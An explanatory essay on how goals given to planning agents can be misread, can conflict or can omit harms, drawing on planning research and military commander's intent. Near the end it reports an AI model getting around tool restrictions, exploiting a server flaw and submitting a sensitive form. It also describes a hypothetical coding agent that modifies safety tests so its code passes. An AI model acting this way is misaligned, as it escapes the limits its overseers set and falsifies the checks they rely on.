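A request can have two readings even when every word in it is clear. Someone who asks an agent to find out a fact normally doesn't want the agent to change it. But if the goal only requires the agent to know the fact at the end, the agent can succeed by changing the fact instead of discovering it.

Suppose the flood coordinator wants to know whether a floodgate above district B is open. The drone can fly there and look for 10 units of energy, or the agent can send a radio command that closes the gate for 1 unit. If K means "the agent knows that", the goal is:

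K(gate open) ∨ K(gate closed)

Looking at the gate achieves the goal of knowing whether it is open, but so does closing it, since the agent then knows that the gate is closed. An agent that minimises energy will send the command to close it. This may push water into another district, and the coordinator still won't know whether the gate had been open.

*An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) addressed this problem with a planning language called UWL. A designer can annotate a UWL goal to show that the agent should find out a fact, which stops the planner from achieving the goal by changing that fact. With this annotation on the floodgate goal, the agent has to check the floodgate. Etzioni and Weld's internet program used a representation language that drew on the same work.

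If the gate had been closed all along, both plans would end with a closed gate and an agent that knew it was closed. They would differ only in how the agent came to know, so a test of the final state could not distinguish them. The annotation therefore has to restrict the plan itself.

This solution works because researchers noticed two particular readings and gave designers a way to distinguish them. Nobody has listed the readings of "help" in this way, so the coordinator and the designers would first have to notice that "reach the most people" and "save those in danger" can lead to different flights.

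### How commanders word their intent

Officers also write unclear statements of intent. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* (2001) lists faults that a Marine Corps staff training programme had observed. Some statements ran to several pages, which made the purpose hard to find. Others described what the force should do and how, but not why. Sometimes the staff had written the statement, so it did not express the commander's own view. Commanders also used terms inconsistently. The article advises them to use standard military vocabulary and to explain important words with a phrase such as "by defeat I mean".

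The article's model statement still relies heavily on the reader's training. Its purpose is "Restore the Blueland border", and its end state includes an enemy formation "defeated", a term it does not define. Marines may know from doctrine what the word means, but a designer encoding the statement could count the enemy as defeated when it withdraws, when it surrenders, or only when none of its vehicles still works. These tests would lead to very different amounts of killing. "Restore" is also ambiguous, since it could mean placing troops along the border or the harder task of making it secure.

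Dotterer, in *Commander's Intent*, reports that company commanders at a US Army training centre often gave lengthy guidance under the heading of intent. Some were copying long or vague statements from the headquarters above them, and others had received several conflicting missions. Dotterer advises them to ask their superior what the most important thing is that the company must do. They can also complete the sentence "If we do nothing else during tomorrow's mission, we must ...".

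This exercise could have helped the flood coordinator. "We must reach the six people in B" would settle where the drone should go, as would "we must prevent as many deaths as possible" once the agent had data on the risks. But the coordinator could equally have completed the sentence with "help the people cut off by the water", which would leave the destination unclear. The exercise forces a choice of priority, but it removes an ambiguity only if the answer distinguishes between the options the agent will face. Neither article reports how common these faults are or how often they spoil a mission, so the articles are better evidence of the kinds of fault than of their effects.

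### The case for leaving room

A commander may have good reason to word a purpose loosely, because loose wording leaves subordinates more room to use their own judgment when the plan no longer fits. The Marine Corps Association cites doctrine that, like the Army's, expects subordinates to use their judgment in this way.

An instruction can harmlessly leave a choice open if the person who gave it would not care which option the agent picks. For example, Etzioni and Weld's program accepted a request to print a file on "any free printer in the building" because the user did not mind which printer it chose.

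The flood example can show what room for judgment is worth. Suppose the coordinator has to write the instructions before knowing whether the six people in B face a 50% risk or have already left. Both are equally likely.

| Instruction and reading | People still in B | People have left B | Average deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fly to B" | 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| "Help", read as preventing deaths | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.95 |
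| "Help", read as reaching the most people | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If p is the probability that the agent chooses the right reading, the vague instruction averts 0.9 + 1.05p deaths on average. It does better than "Fly to B" when p is above about 57%. Now suppose a less surprising alternative, in which the six people are certainly still in B but their risk may be only 10%. "Fly to B" then averts 1.8 deaths on average, and "help" does better only if p is above 86%. In this example, a vague instruction is easier to justify when the specific order is more likely to become useless.

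However, the coordinator could have stated a clear purpose, such as "prevent as many deaths as possible", and still left the agent free to choose between districts. The average would have been 1.95, with no risk of the agent misreading "help". Under Marine Corps doctrine, a purpose should be clear and easily understood, so the doctrine's defence of initiative supports leaving the method open more than it supports a vague purpose.

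Vague purposes are easier to justify when commanders cannot state in advance everything they care about. A coordinator who wrote only about deaths might also want the drone to take medicine to someone in severe pain, which the word "help" would allow. An agent can interpret "help" this way only if it has the kind of background that lets a trained subordinate fill such gaps. Language models can supply much of the general knowledge, but not a preference peculiar to one coordinator, such as pairing the red cylinder with the green basket.

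The agent would also have to keep the plausible readings open while it plans. If the designers encode "help" as the number of people contacted, they have already made the judgment that the vague wording was meant to leave to the agent. An agent that kept both readings could work out the best flight under each. With a 10% risk in B, it would go to A and C, which is best under both readings. With a 50% risk, it would find that the best flight depends on the reading, and it could ask the coordinator which reading to follow.

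## Key tasks that conflict in some circumstances

The flood coordinator's key tasks are clearer than the purpose, but the agent can do them all only while both drones work. If one fails, the other has to leave the bridge to survey anything, so the agent can no longer both finish the surveys and keep the radio relay up "at all times". Each task is reasonable, and they conflict only because of a drone failure, which the coordinator did not mention.

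### Goals that conflict only sometimes

*Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) studies this problem in software projects, where engineers collect goals from many people before anyone builds the system. Goals conflict conditionally if a system can meet them together in general but not in some possible circumstance, called the boundary condition. Requirements engineers call this kind of conflict "divergence". The word has a different sense when it describes an agent that satisfies its mission while defeating the mission's purpose.

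A common example is a mine with a pump and two sensors. The pump must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane in the mine, presumably because its motor could ignite the gas. Let h stand for high water, m for methane and p for the pump being on. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, uses □ for "always", ◇ for "at some point" and ○ for "at the next moment". The two rules are:

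□(h → ○p)

□(m → ○¬p)

A controller can obey both as long as high water and methane never occur together. The boundary condition is therefore ◇(h ∧ m).

*Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) restates the 1998 definition as three conditions. Dom stands for the domain properties (facts about the world, such as natural laws), G₁ to Gₙ for the goals, and BC for the boundary condition.

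1. Logical inconsistency: {Dom, BC, G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ} ⊨ false. If BC holds, no course of events satisfies every goal. Just after high water and methane occur together, the pump would have to be both on and off.
2. Minimality: {Dom, BC, all goals except Gᵢ} ⊭ false, for each i. Dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable. Without the methane rule the pump can run, and without the water rule it can stay off. This condition also excludes circumstances that could never occur.
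3. Non-triviality: BC ≠ ¬(G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ). The boundary condition may not simply be that at least one goal fails. Otherwise, two unrelated rules would count as conflicting just because someone could break one of them.

Van Lamsweerde and colleagues also described patterns of goals that produce conflicts, and one of these patterns fits the flood mission. One goal requires the agent to achieve something after a first event. Another goal forbids a certain condition after a second event, and the agent cannot achieve the first goal without bringing that condition about. The goals then conflict if both events occur. In the flood mission, the agent must survey any district that is waiting. Once only one drone works, the relay task forbids it to leave the bridge, but it cannot survey a district without leaving. The boundary condition is:

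◇(a district is waiting ∧ only one drone works)

The conflict also depends on the domain. *Analysis of KAOS Meta-model* (Matulevičius and Heymans, 2005) explains that in KAOS, a language for modelling goals, a conflict links goals, domain properties and a boundary condition. If the bridge had a radio mast, one drone could survey all three districts while the mast relayed messages. The same key tasks would then not conflict after the loss of a drone, so nobody can find the conflict from the statement of intent alone.

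### Searching for boundary conditions

An ordinary consistency check passes the mine-pump rules, because a controller can obey both in a mine without methane. To find the circumstances in which they clash, Degiovanni and colleagues use a tableau, a graph of all the ways in which events could satisfy a set of formulas. Their tool works in four steps:

1. It combines the goals and domain properties and breaks them into simpler requirements. "Always f" becomes "f now, and always f from the next moment". "f or g" splits the graph into two branches.
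2. It deletes branches that contain a contradiction or that promise an event which never comes. If nothing remains, the goals contradict each other outright.
3. It looks for ways to leave the remaining graph, and for paths that go on forever without reaching a promised event. Each of these yields a candidate boundary condition.
4. It tests the candidates against the three conditions and discards those that fail.

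In the worked example, the pump has to respond at once instead of at the next moment. Three kinds of state then obey both rules: no methane and low water, no methane and the pump on, or low water and the pump off. The tool's boundary condition is that the mine at some point enters any other state:

◇((¬h ∧ m ∧ p) ∨ (h ∧ (m ∨ ¬p)))

This formula is more general than ◇(h ∧ m), which Degiovanni and colleagues count as an advantage, but it is so general that it is true exactly when the controller breaks one of the rules. If there is high water and methane, for example, a running pump breaks the methane rule and an idle pump breaks the water rule. The third condition should exclude such a formula, but the tool checks that condition only by comparing how the formulas are written.

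Their railway-crossing example has the same defect. Its goals are to avoid collisions and to keep the gate closed when a train approaches. Cars can enter only through an open gate, so the second goal helps achieve the first. The tool still reports a conflict, and the formula for that conflict reduces to "a car and a train are on the crossing together, or the gate is open as a train approaches".

The tool was fast on six example systems, running on a desktop computer:

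| System | Candidates | Boundary conditions kept | Total seconds | Literals in the largest formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift controller | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 6 |
| Railway crossing | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 9 |
| TCP network protocol | 2 | 2 | 1.31 | 14 |
| Cash machine | 4 | 3 | 2.71 | 13 |
| Telephone | 4 | 1 | 11.43 | 13 |
| London Ambulance Service | 1 | 1 | 11.68 | 42 |

Few engineers could read a formula with 42 literals (facts or their negations), and Degiovanni and colleagues consider readability one of the most important problems left to solve. Their method can also miss conflicts. For example, if one goal requires p to hold at every moment after the first and another requires p to be false at some point, the goals conflict when p holds at the start. The tool cannot find this boundary condition, which is simply p, because all its formulas contain a temporal operator.

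Later tools search more widely. Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm, which found boundary conditions that related methods could not generate and handled specifications that defeated them. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) replaced this with local search, and Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals*, used the logical structure of the goals to guide the work. Xia and colleagues also point out that one conflict can have several boundary conditions. One of their alternatives for the mine pump is:

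(h ∧ ○¬p) ∨ ◇(m ∧ ○p)

This formula means almost the same as "the controller breaks a rule", except that a breach of the water rule must come at the first moment. A tool that produces more formulas like this has not necessarily found more circumstances that should worry an engineer.

Other tools help engineers decide what to do about the conflicts they find. *Goal-Conflict Likelihood Assessment based on Model Counting* estimates how likely each conflict is without needing probabilities for events in the domain. However, a count of possible event sequences could underestimate the risk of losing a drone in a storm. *ACoRe* (2023) automatically resolves conflicts that engineers have already identified. One possible repair for the mine would be to run the pump at high water unless there is methane. This removes the contradiction by allowing a flood, and the mine's operators should decide whether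 that is acceptable.

*LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) combines small language models with automated consistency checks to turn informal requirements into conflict-free temporal logic. A check that looks only for outright contradictions will pass the mine-pump rules. In *QUARE* (2026), language-model agents negotiate over requirements. The system first flags pairs with similar text, so it may miss a survey task and a relay task that share hardly any words. If the agents still disagree after three rounds, it falls back on priority weights.

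People can also help find conflicts. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a session in which two requirements experts and the engineer of a body sensor network used automatically detected conflicts to negotiate changes to the system. The study was preliminary, but it found that unresolved obstacles were a major source of conflicts in particular situations. For the flood mission, someone would have to ask what could stop a drone from flying. If the designers build their model on the assumption that two drones will always work, no search of that model will find the conflict.

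### Choosing which goals to keep

If nobody finds the conflict in advance and one drone fails, a classical planner that has to achieve every goal will report that no plan exists. *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (Smith, 2004) describes having more goals than can be achieved as a common difficulty at NASA, where telescopes receive more requests than they can fulfil and a Mars rover has the energy to visit only a few rocks. In oversubscription planning, each goal has a value, and the planner looks for the most valuable set of goals achievable with the available time and resources.

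The simplest method is greedy. The agent takes the goals in order of priority and keeps each one that still fits. This works reasonably well if the energy a goal needs does not depend on what the agent did before, but for a rover it does. In Smith's example, a rover has 8 units of energy. From its current position, it needs 7 units to sample rock 1, 5 to photograph rock 1 and 5 to photograph rock 2. The rover can do both jobs at rock 1 with exactly 8 units because it drives there only once. The drive takes 4 units, the sample 3 and the picture 1. Adding the separate totals would put every pair of goals over 8 units, including this one.

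Smith's planner first solves a simplified routing problem, in which a traveller with limited fuel collects prizes from cities, then uses the best route to decide which goals to pursue and in what order. In rover simulations with 10 to 100 randomly placed rocks, its plans were typically worth 10% to 30% more on average than greedy ones. Smith notes that the routing problem leaves out events that must happen at set times, such as communication. The routing problem also gives each goal a fixed reward, whatever else the rover achieves.

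When goals change during a mission, the agent may repeatedly have to choose which ones to drop. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) presents an efficient way to update an agent's strategy when it receives a new goal. The method can detect that no strategy guarantees all the goals, but it does not determine which to drop. Finding a largest achievable set of goals may require the agent to try exponentially many combinations.

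### One drone and three time slots

In the flood mission, suppose one drone has failed and three time slots remain before dark, when the rescue boats stop. Surveying a district takes one slot and scores 4. The relay scores 10 only if it is up in all three slots, because the task requires it "at all times". The boats receive locations only over the relay, and sending one district's locations takes two slots. The remaining drone can store what it finds and send it from the bridge.

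| Plan | Score | What the boats receive |
|---|---|---|
| Survey A, B and C | 12 | Nothing, because the relay is down |
| Relay for three slots | 10 | Nothing, because there are no locations to send |
| Survey two districts, then relay for one slot | 8 | No complete set of locations |
| Survey one district, then relay for two slots | 4 | The locations from one district |

A greedy agent starts with the relay, which has the highest value, and scores 10. A better planner finds the three surveys and scores 12. This planner maximises the objective its designers gave it, and its checks show three completed surveys, but nobody on a roof is closer to rescue because the only plan that helps anyone has the lowest score in the table.

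Explaining the conflict to the coordinator might not reveal that plan. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system that tells users which goals clash and which they could drop. In its example, cooking dinner and taking the children to a match both need the evening, so the user can give up either. The drone can resolve its conflict without dropping any task unnecessarily in two ways, by dropping the relay or by dropping all three surveys, but both lead to plans that send nothing. The useful plan is not among these options because it does not keep the relay up at all times and also skips two surveys that the drone could have finished once it had given up the relay.

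### Priorities and weights

Designers could give the tasks a fixed order of priority. If the relay comes first, the drone hovers over the bridge with nothing to send. If the surveys come first, it finds people but cannot report them. A fixed order suits the mine better, provided its operators always consider an explosion worse than a flood. They might think differently if rising water trapped miners and the methane reading was barely above the threshold. A directive that outranks every task is also a fixed priority and can fail in the same way.

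Changing the weights does not help the drone either. Let a survey be worth a and the full relay be worth r. The useful plan scores a, while three surveys score 3a, so the surveys win for any positive a. The designers might then reward the relay for each slot in which it is up. If each slot is worth r, the useful plan scores:

a + 2r = ⅓(3a) + ⅔(3r)

The score for a plan that combines surveys and relay is a weighted average of the scores for three surveys and for three slots of relay, so it can never beat both. At best, when a equals r, all the plans tie. Rewarding each slot of relay weakens "at all times" to "as often as possible", but still gives the agent no reason to combine the relay with a survey.

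The underlying problem is that a survey is worth something only if its results reach the boats. Do, Benton and colleagues, in *Planning with Goal Utility Dependencies*, note that earlier planners of this kind treated goals as independent and added up their values. They built two planners that drop this assumption. Russell and Holden (2010), in *Handling Goal Utility Dependencies in a Satisfiability Framework*, give the example of a picture and a rock sample from the same site, which should be worth more together than the sum of their separate values, whereas a second set of chairs may only clutter a room. Their planner maximises the value of the combination of goals achieved, minus the cost of the actions.

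In the worst case, designers have to give a value to every combination. Three surveys and a relay have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and 20 tasks have 1,048,576. Russell and Holden reduce the work by dividing the goals into small, possibly overlapping groups and adding up the groups' values. In some test domains, their planner solved two to three times as many subproblems as an alternative. But they generated the values at random, so the tests show how well a planner can use dependencies already specified, not whether designers would specify the right ones.

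Even a complete table of 16 values would not be enough for the flood mission. "Survey A, then relay for two slots" and "relay for two slots, then survey A" both complete only one key task, the survey of A, so the table would give them the same value. But only the first plan sends any locations. The designers need to add a goal that the coordinator never wrote down, such as "the boats receive the locations from A". If this goal is worth more than 8 points, the useful plan scores more than 12 and ranks first.

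Estlin and Gaines point out in *An Optimization Framework for Interdependent Planning Goals* that the right dependency can also change from one mission to the next. If the drone could send its findings to the boats by satellite, the surveys would no longer depend on the relay, and three surveys would be the best plan. An agent that kept the old values would waste two slots over the bridge.

### Giving each task a purpose

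The coordinator could have supplied the missing goal by following U.S. Army doctrine and giving each key task a purpose: "survey districts A, B and C to find people for the boats" and "keep the relay up so that the boats receive their locations". Under that doctrine, subordinates use the key tasks to keep working toward the end state when the original concept no longer fits the situation. A trained subordinate who read these instructions would probably see that surveying one district with a working relay is better than surveying all three without one.

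The Army has changed its mind about whether intent should contain key tasks. Leakey (2015), in *Disciplined Initiative and The Commander's Intent*, recounts that commanders had been writing "laundry lists" of everything they thought necessary. Staffs could not tell which tasks were key, and many took the list as an order to follow a particular course of action. The Army therefore removed key tasks from the commander's intent in the March 2010 edition of its manual on the operations process, then restored them in May 2012. It may have begun dropping them earlier, since the 2008 operations manual, as quoted by Armchair General, defined intent by purpose and end state alone.

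Leakey, who taught tactics at the Army's staff college, considers the removal of key tasks too hasty. Subordinate commanders often start planning from an early warning order, and without key tasks the order's statement of intent gave them little to work with. The article offers professional judgement instead of data, but the flood mission illustrates the problem. Without key tasks, the mission's statement would contain only a vague purpose and an end state that does not mention the relay. An agent with one drone would then survey all three districts and leave the bridge.

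Long lists also have a drawback, because each new task can conflict with those already there. Three tasks form 3 pairs and 20 tasks form 190, not counting conflicts among three or more tasks. Leakey recommends a short list in which each item includes its reason, for example "Sever ENY LOCs" (enemy lines of communication) to isolate the enemy's offensive capability.

Designers of an agent still have to encode each reason as a condition that software can test. "To support the rescue" would be as vague as "help". A reason can also be incomplete. Suppose people stranded in district B use the same relay to call for medical advice, but the coordinator mentions only the boats. The agent would leave the bridge to survey a district and cut off those calls, because nothing in its instructions indicated that they mattered.

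If the coordinator states both uses of the relay, the agent can see what would be lost if it left, but not whether finding new people is worth an hour without medical calls. The mine example has a similar problem. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* gives the system's main goal as avoiding a flood. An agent that knew only this goal would favour running the pump even when methane is present. Adding "to prevent an explosion" to the methane rule would correct that bias and might lead the agent to look for another way to remove the water. If the pump is the only equipment available, the two purposes conflict just as the rules did, and someone has to decide which danger to accept.

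## End states that leave out unforeseen circumstances

The flood coordinator's end state is "all three districts surveyed, drones back at base". It is clearly worded, and two working drones can reach it without any conflict between the key tasks. But it may still leave out something important. The agent may damage something along the way that the coordinator never thought to mention, or the flood may change the situation so much that reaching the end state no longer helps anyone.

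### Damage that the goal does not mention

*The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a software agent whose user tells it to reduce disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up. In the paper's other example, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy road.

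The paper takes from Isaac Asimov's fiction the idea that avoiding harm should outrank obeying orders, and turns it into two constraints that a planner can check. A dont-disturb constraint gives a condition that the agent must never make false. For the disk, the condition C(f) could be "file f is either on tape or still on the disk". Let W₀ be the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ the state after the agent's j-th action. For every file f, the constraint requires:

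if C(f) holds in W₀, then C(f) holds in every Wⱼ

Under a dont-disturb constraint, the agent only has to avoid causing new violations, so it need not recover a file that was already missing. These constraints can never contradict each other, because doing nothing satisfies them all.

A restore constraint is weaker because it lets the agent make the condition false while it works, provided the condition is true again at the end. For example, the agent may uncompress old mail to search it if it compresses the files again afterwards. Dont-disturb constraints outrank the user's order, and the order outranks restore constraints. The agent will therefore refuse to free disk space if it can only do so by deleting unsaved files, but it will leave a file uncompressed if the order requires that.

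Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it checks the action's effects against every dont-disturb constraint. If it finds a possible violation, it has four possible repairs. Suppose people stranded in the flood call for help on handheld radios, and the drones' relay would drown out channel 1. A constraint protects the condition "residents can call on channel 1 or channel 2", and at the start only channel 1 is in use.

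1. Disavow: the planner keeps the action if its harmful effect was already true at the start. If channel 1 was dead before the mission, the relay makes nothing worse.
2. Confront: if the harm occurs only under some condition, the planner makes that condition false. If the relay drowns out channel 1 only at full power, the agent can turn the power down.
3. Evade: the planner satisfies the constraint in another way. The agent can open channel 2 before it switches on the relay.
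4. Refuse: the planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal, such as a relay on a different frequency.

In the disk example, the planner cannot disavow the harm, because the document exists at the start, and cannot confront it, because deleting the document removes it under any conditions. The planner can either copy the document to tape before deleting it or not delete it.

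These checks add little work for each action, but they protect only what someone has listed. If the user had protected only documents, the agent could have freed the same space by deleting photographs. A coordinator who doesn't know about the handheld radios cannot write a constraint for them. Some recent agents have similar standing rules, called directives, which also depend on their authors' foresight.

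Weld and Etzioni also assume that the agent knows the full state of the world and that nothing else changes it, neither of which is true in a flood. Their two constraints also don't suit resources that a task has to use up. Weld and Etzioni suggest telling the agent to consume as little of a valuable resource as possible, but warn that it might then have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least.

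### Planning for fewer side effects

An agent that changed as little as possible might not need a list of protected conditions. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* (2021), define a side effect as any change that results from a plan but is not specified in the goal. Their simplest planner looks for the plan with the fewest such changes.

Counting changes only at the end can miss harm that happens earlier. Suppose someone unlocks the house, goes shopping, and closes and locks the door only after returning. The door ends up as it began, but the house stood open while they were out. An alternative measure adds up the differences from the starting state after every action, which would favour locking the door before leaving.

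Klassen and McIlraith also proposed measuring harm to others by the goals that a plan puts out of their reach. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), tested both approaches. Their planner receives a list of pairs, each consisting of an agent i and a goal g that this agent might want to reach later. Each pair has a weight w(g, i), which can represent the goal's importance or the probability that the agent will pursue it. A plan's score is the total weight of the goals that it puts out of reach:

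score = Σ w(g, i) × [agent i can no longer reach g]

The term in brackets is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. To find the plan with the lowest score, the planner first reaches its own goal and saves a copy of the resulting state. It then checks whether each other agent can reach its own goal from that copy, and adds a penalty for every failure.

In one test, a robot truck has to drive to a factory but leaks oil on every square it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain, but neither will cross oil. The truck can clean up to three squares.

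| What the planner minimises | Unrequested changes | Animals' goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 17 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 seconds |
| Unrequested changes | 13 | 3 of 3 | 20.2 seconds |
| Blocked goals | not reported | 1 of 3 | 38.0 seconds |

Minimising changes led the truck to clean up some oil, but not where the animals needed to walk. In another problem, on a tiled floor, the plan with the fewest changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. A plan that makes fewer changes can therefore do more harm.

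Minimising blocked goals worked better. It left every listed goal within reach in all 12 test problems except the truck problem. Ordinary plans had already blocked nothing in seven of the 12, so only five could be improved. Planning took between 14 and 97 seconds, compared with half a second or less for an ordinary plan.

This planner still needs a list, but of goals rather than protected conditions. It would keep the residents' radio channel clear if someone had listed "residents call for help" as a goal. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot could even disrupt unlisted goals more in order to preserve the listed ones. Their planner also accounts only for what others do after it has finished, but the residents need their radios during the mission.

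Both papers depend on a vocabulary that can express the damage. Klassen and McIlraith note that if the goal does not mention that a vase should stay intact, the planning language may have no way to represent a broken vase. The flood domain has no predicate for a resident's radio call, so the relay could drown out every call without increasing the side-effect count.

### When an objective omits an attribute

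The damage can grow as an agent gets better at pursuing an incomplete objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L attributes, each of which a person would like to increase. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. The agent's objective covers only some of them, and the agent keeps improving those as far as the constraints allow. Their theorem gives conditions under which this eventually pushes the person's utility below any level u, however low. It requires two things:

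1. The states that are both possible and at least as good as u form a compact set, for every u. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it has a floor, the floor must be low enough for the loss to reach the level in question.

Diminishing returns can produce the first condition. For example, it holds if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each increase uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

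A two-attribute version of the radio problem meets these requirements. Let x be the strength of the relay's signal and y the clarity of the residents' calls. Both can be negative, because a signal can be weaker than the noise around it. Each step up on either scale halves that scale's share of the harm from poor communication, so the total harm is 2⁻ˣ + 2⁻ʸ. Turning up the relay by one step reduces the clarity of the residents' calls by one step, and with the best equipment x + y can be at most 4.

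| Relay x | Calls y | Harm from weak relay | Harm from lost calls | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.02 | 4.00 | 4.02 |
| 8 | −4 | 0.00 | 16.00 | 16.00 |

Suppose the designers tell the agent to make the relay as strong as possible, starting from x = 1. The first step reduces the total harm, so the objective would look good in a short trial. The second step cancels that gain, and each step after that nearly doubles the harm. If a limit on the transmitter stopped y from falling below 1, the agent would finish at x = 3 with the same total harm as at the start. The theorem's second condition would then fail, and the mistake in the objective would do little damage.

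The coordinator's actual end state, like most planning goals, is a test that the agent passes or fails, so the agent doesn't need the strongest possible relay. If the test were x ≥ 2, an agent that turned up the power until it passed would stop at the best row in the table. A threshold therefore removes the pressure to keep sacrificing y, but it doesn't protect y. Another transmitter might reach x = 2 while pushing y down to −4, for a total harm of 16.25, and an agent that saves energy would choose that transmitter if it used less power.

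Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if the agent keeps every omitted attribute constant, because any gain on its objective is then a real gain. In the example, y would stay at 3 and the agent could not strengthen the relay, although one step would have helped. They acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. They also propose that people revise the objective as the agent works. In a related approach, the agent infers what its designers meant from the incomplete objective they wrote.

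### Patching the list

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that adding protections after seeing the damage will not be enough for a very capable agent. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer could forbid both tricks, but there are too many others to list in advance.

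The paper supports this with a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ d / p

Here d grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, and p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. When p is small, the objective has to cover many alternatives, because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable.

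These two numbers determine how alarming the bound is. If d were 2.3 bits and p one in a million, the objective would need at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than many photographs take up. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that a plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, but these are rough guesses. The basic result also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend it to agents that generalise within groups of outcomes, and argue that the requirement would remain very large. But people do generalise, and someone told to protect documents will usually think of photographs too.

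Current AI agents find gaps of this kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by its model Claude, some of them on US government websites. In some cases Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

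The link-shortening cases are especially relevant because designers had already restricted what the tool would fetch, but the restriction evidently did not cover the same request in another form. An agent that treated the limit as a reason to stop would have looked for a different source or reported that it could not finish. Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact. They are cases of divergence only if Claude's methods made the results unacceptable to whoever set the tasks.

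### An end state that events have made pointless

An agent can also finish every task without harming anything and still achieve nothing useful. Suppose the survey drone takes off with 200 units of energy and needs 150 to fly over districts A, B and C and return to base. While it is over A, the water rises in C, and the 25 people there move to a school in district D, which is also cut off. The coordinator had no reason to list D. The drone photographs the empty streets of C and lands with 50 units left, although a detour to the school would have taken only 35.

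The agent has met the stated objective, but the coordinator would not accept a result that leaves 25 people unfound. Goal-driven autonomy is meant for surprises, yet its first step finds nothing here:

| Fact at the end of the mission | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Districts A, B and C surveyed | Yes | Yes |
| Both drones at base | Yes | Yes |
| Energy left in the survey drone | 50 | 50 |
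| Location of the people from C | No entry | No entry |

These expectations come from the plan, which comes from the stated goal, so a discrepancy can show that the plan is failing but not that the goal no longer serves its purpose. The move to the school changed neither the route nor the energy use, so it produced no discrepancy.

Better sensing would help only with the first step. Suppose the designers add a predicate for people's locations, and the agent starts with a record of 25 people in C. An observation of empty streets would then contradict that record, and the agent could explain the discrepancy by supposing that the people have left. To form a new goal, the flood agent would also need something like the rescue boat's rule, which sent the boat back to look for missing survivors. The fixed statement allows a flight to D but doesn't reward it, so a planner that saves energy has no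 reason to use 35 units on the flight.

The underlying mistake is to treat a means as the end. The coordinator wanted surveys because they help rescuers find people, but the agent's goal is the surveys themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses reward functions with a slight version of this mistake. In its main example, the end earns a large reward and the means a small one, but an agent that goes for the end must then spend a very long time in a state that earns little, so it does better on average by staying at the means. The flood statement is a more serious case because it counts surveys towards success but not finding people.

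### Goals that depend on a reason

A different rule for giving up goals could at least stop the agent from surveying an empty district. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) sets out formal conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) summarises two versions. A "fanatically" committed agent keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or unachievable. The rescue boat's "succeeded" and "unachievable" tests work in much the same way. An agent with a relativised commitment may also drop the goal when it believes some other specified condition holds.

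That condition can be the loss of the goal's reason. Let p be the goal, q the reason for it, and B(…) mean "the agent believes that". With □ for "always", the agent may drop p when:

B(p) ∨ B(□¬p) ∨ B(¬q)

In the flood mission, p could be "district C is surveyed" and q "there are people in C". If the agent learns before reaching C that everyone has left, the third condition is met and it can skip the survey. A fanatically committed agent would fly there anyway, because C is unsurveyed and the drone can still survey it.

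To send the drone to D rather than just skip C, the agent needs a higher goal that is still worth pursuing, such as "find the people from C". The survey of C is then a subgoal that serves the search, and when the people move, the agent can replace it with a survey of D. Army doctrine would have supplied the same information by attaching a purpose to the key task.

The coordinator's end state is also an obstacle, because it requires all three surveys and the agent may not alter it. A reason can justify dropping one of the agent's own subgoals, but not a survey that the end state requires, unless the coordinator writes that reason into the end state, for example as "all districts with people in them surveyed".

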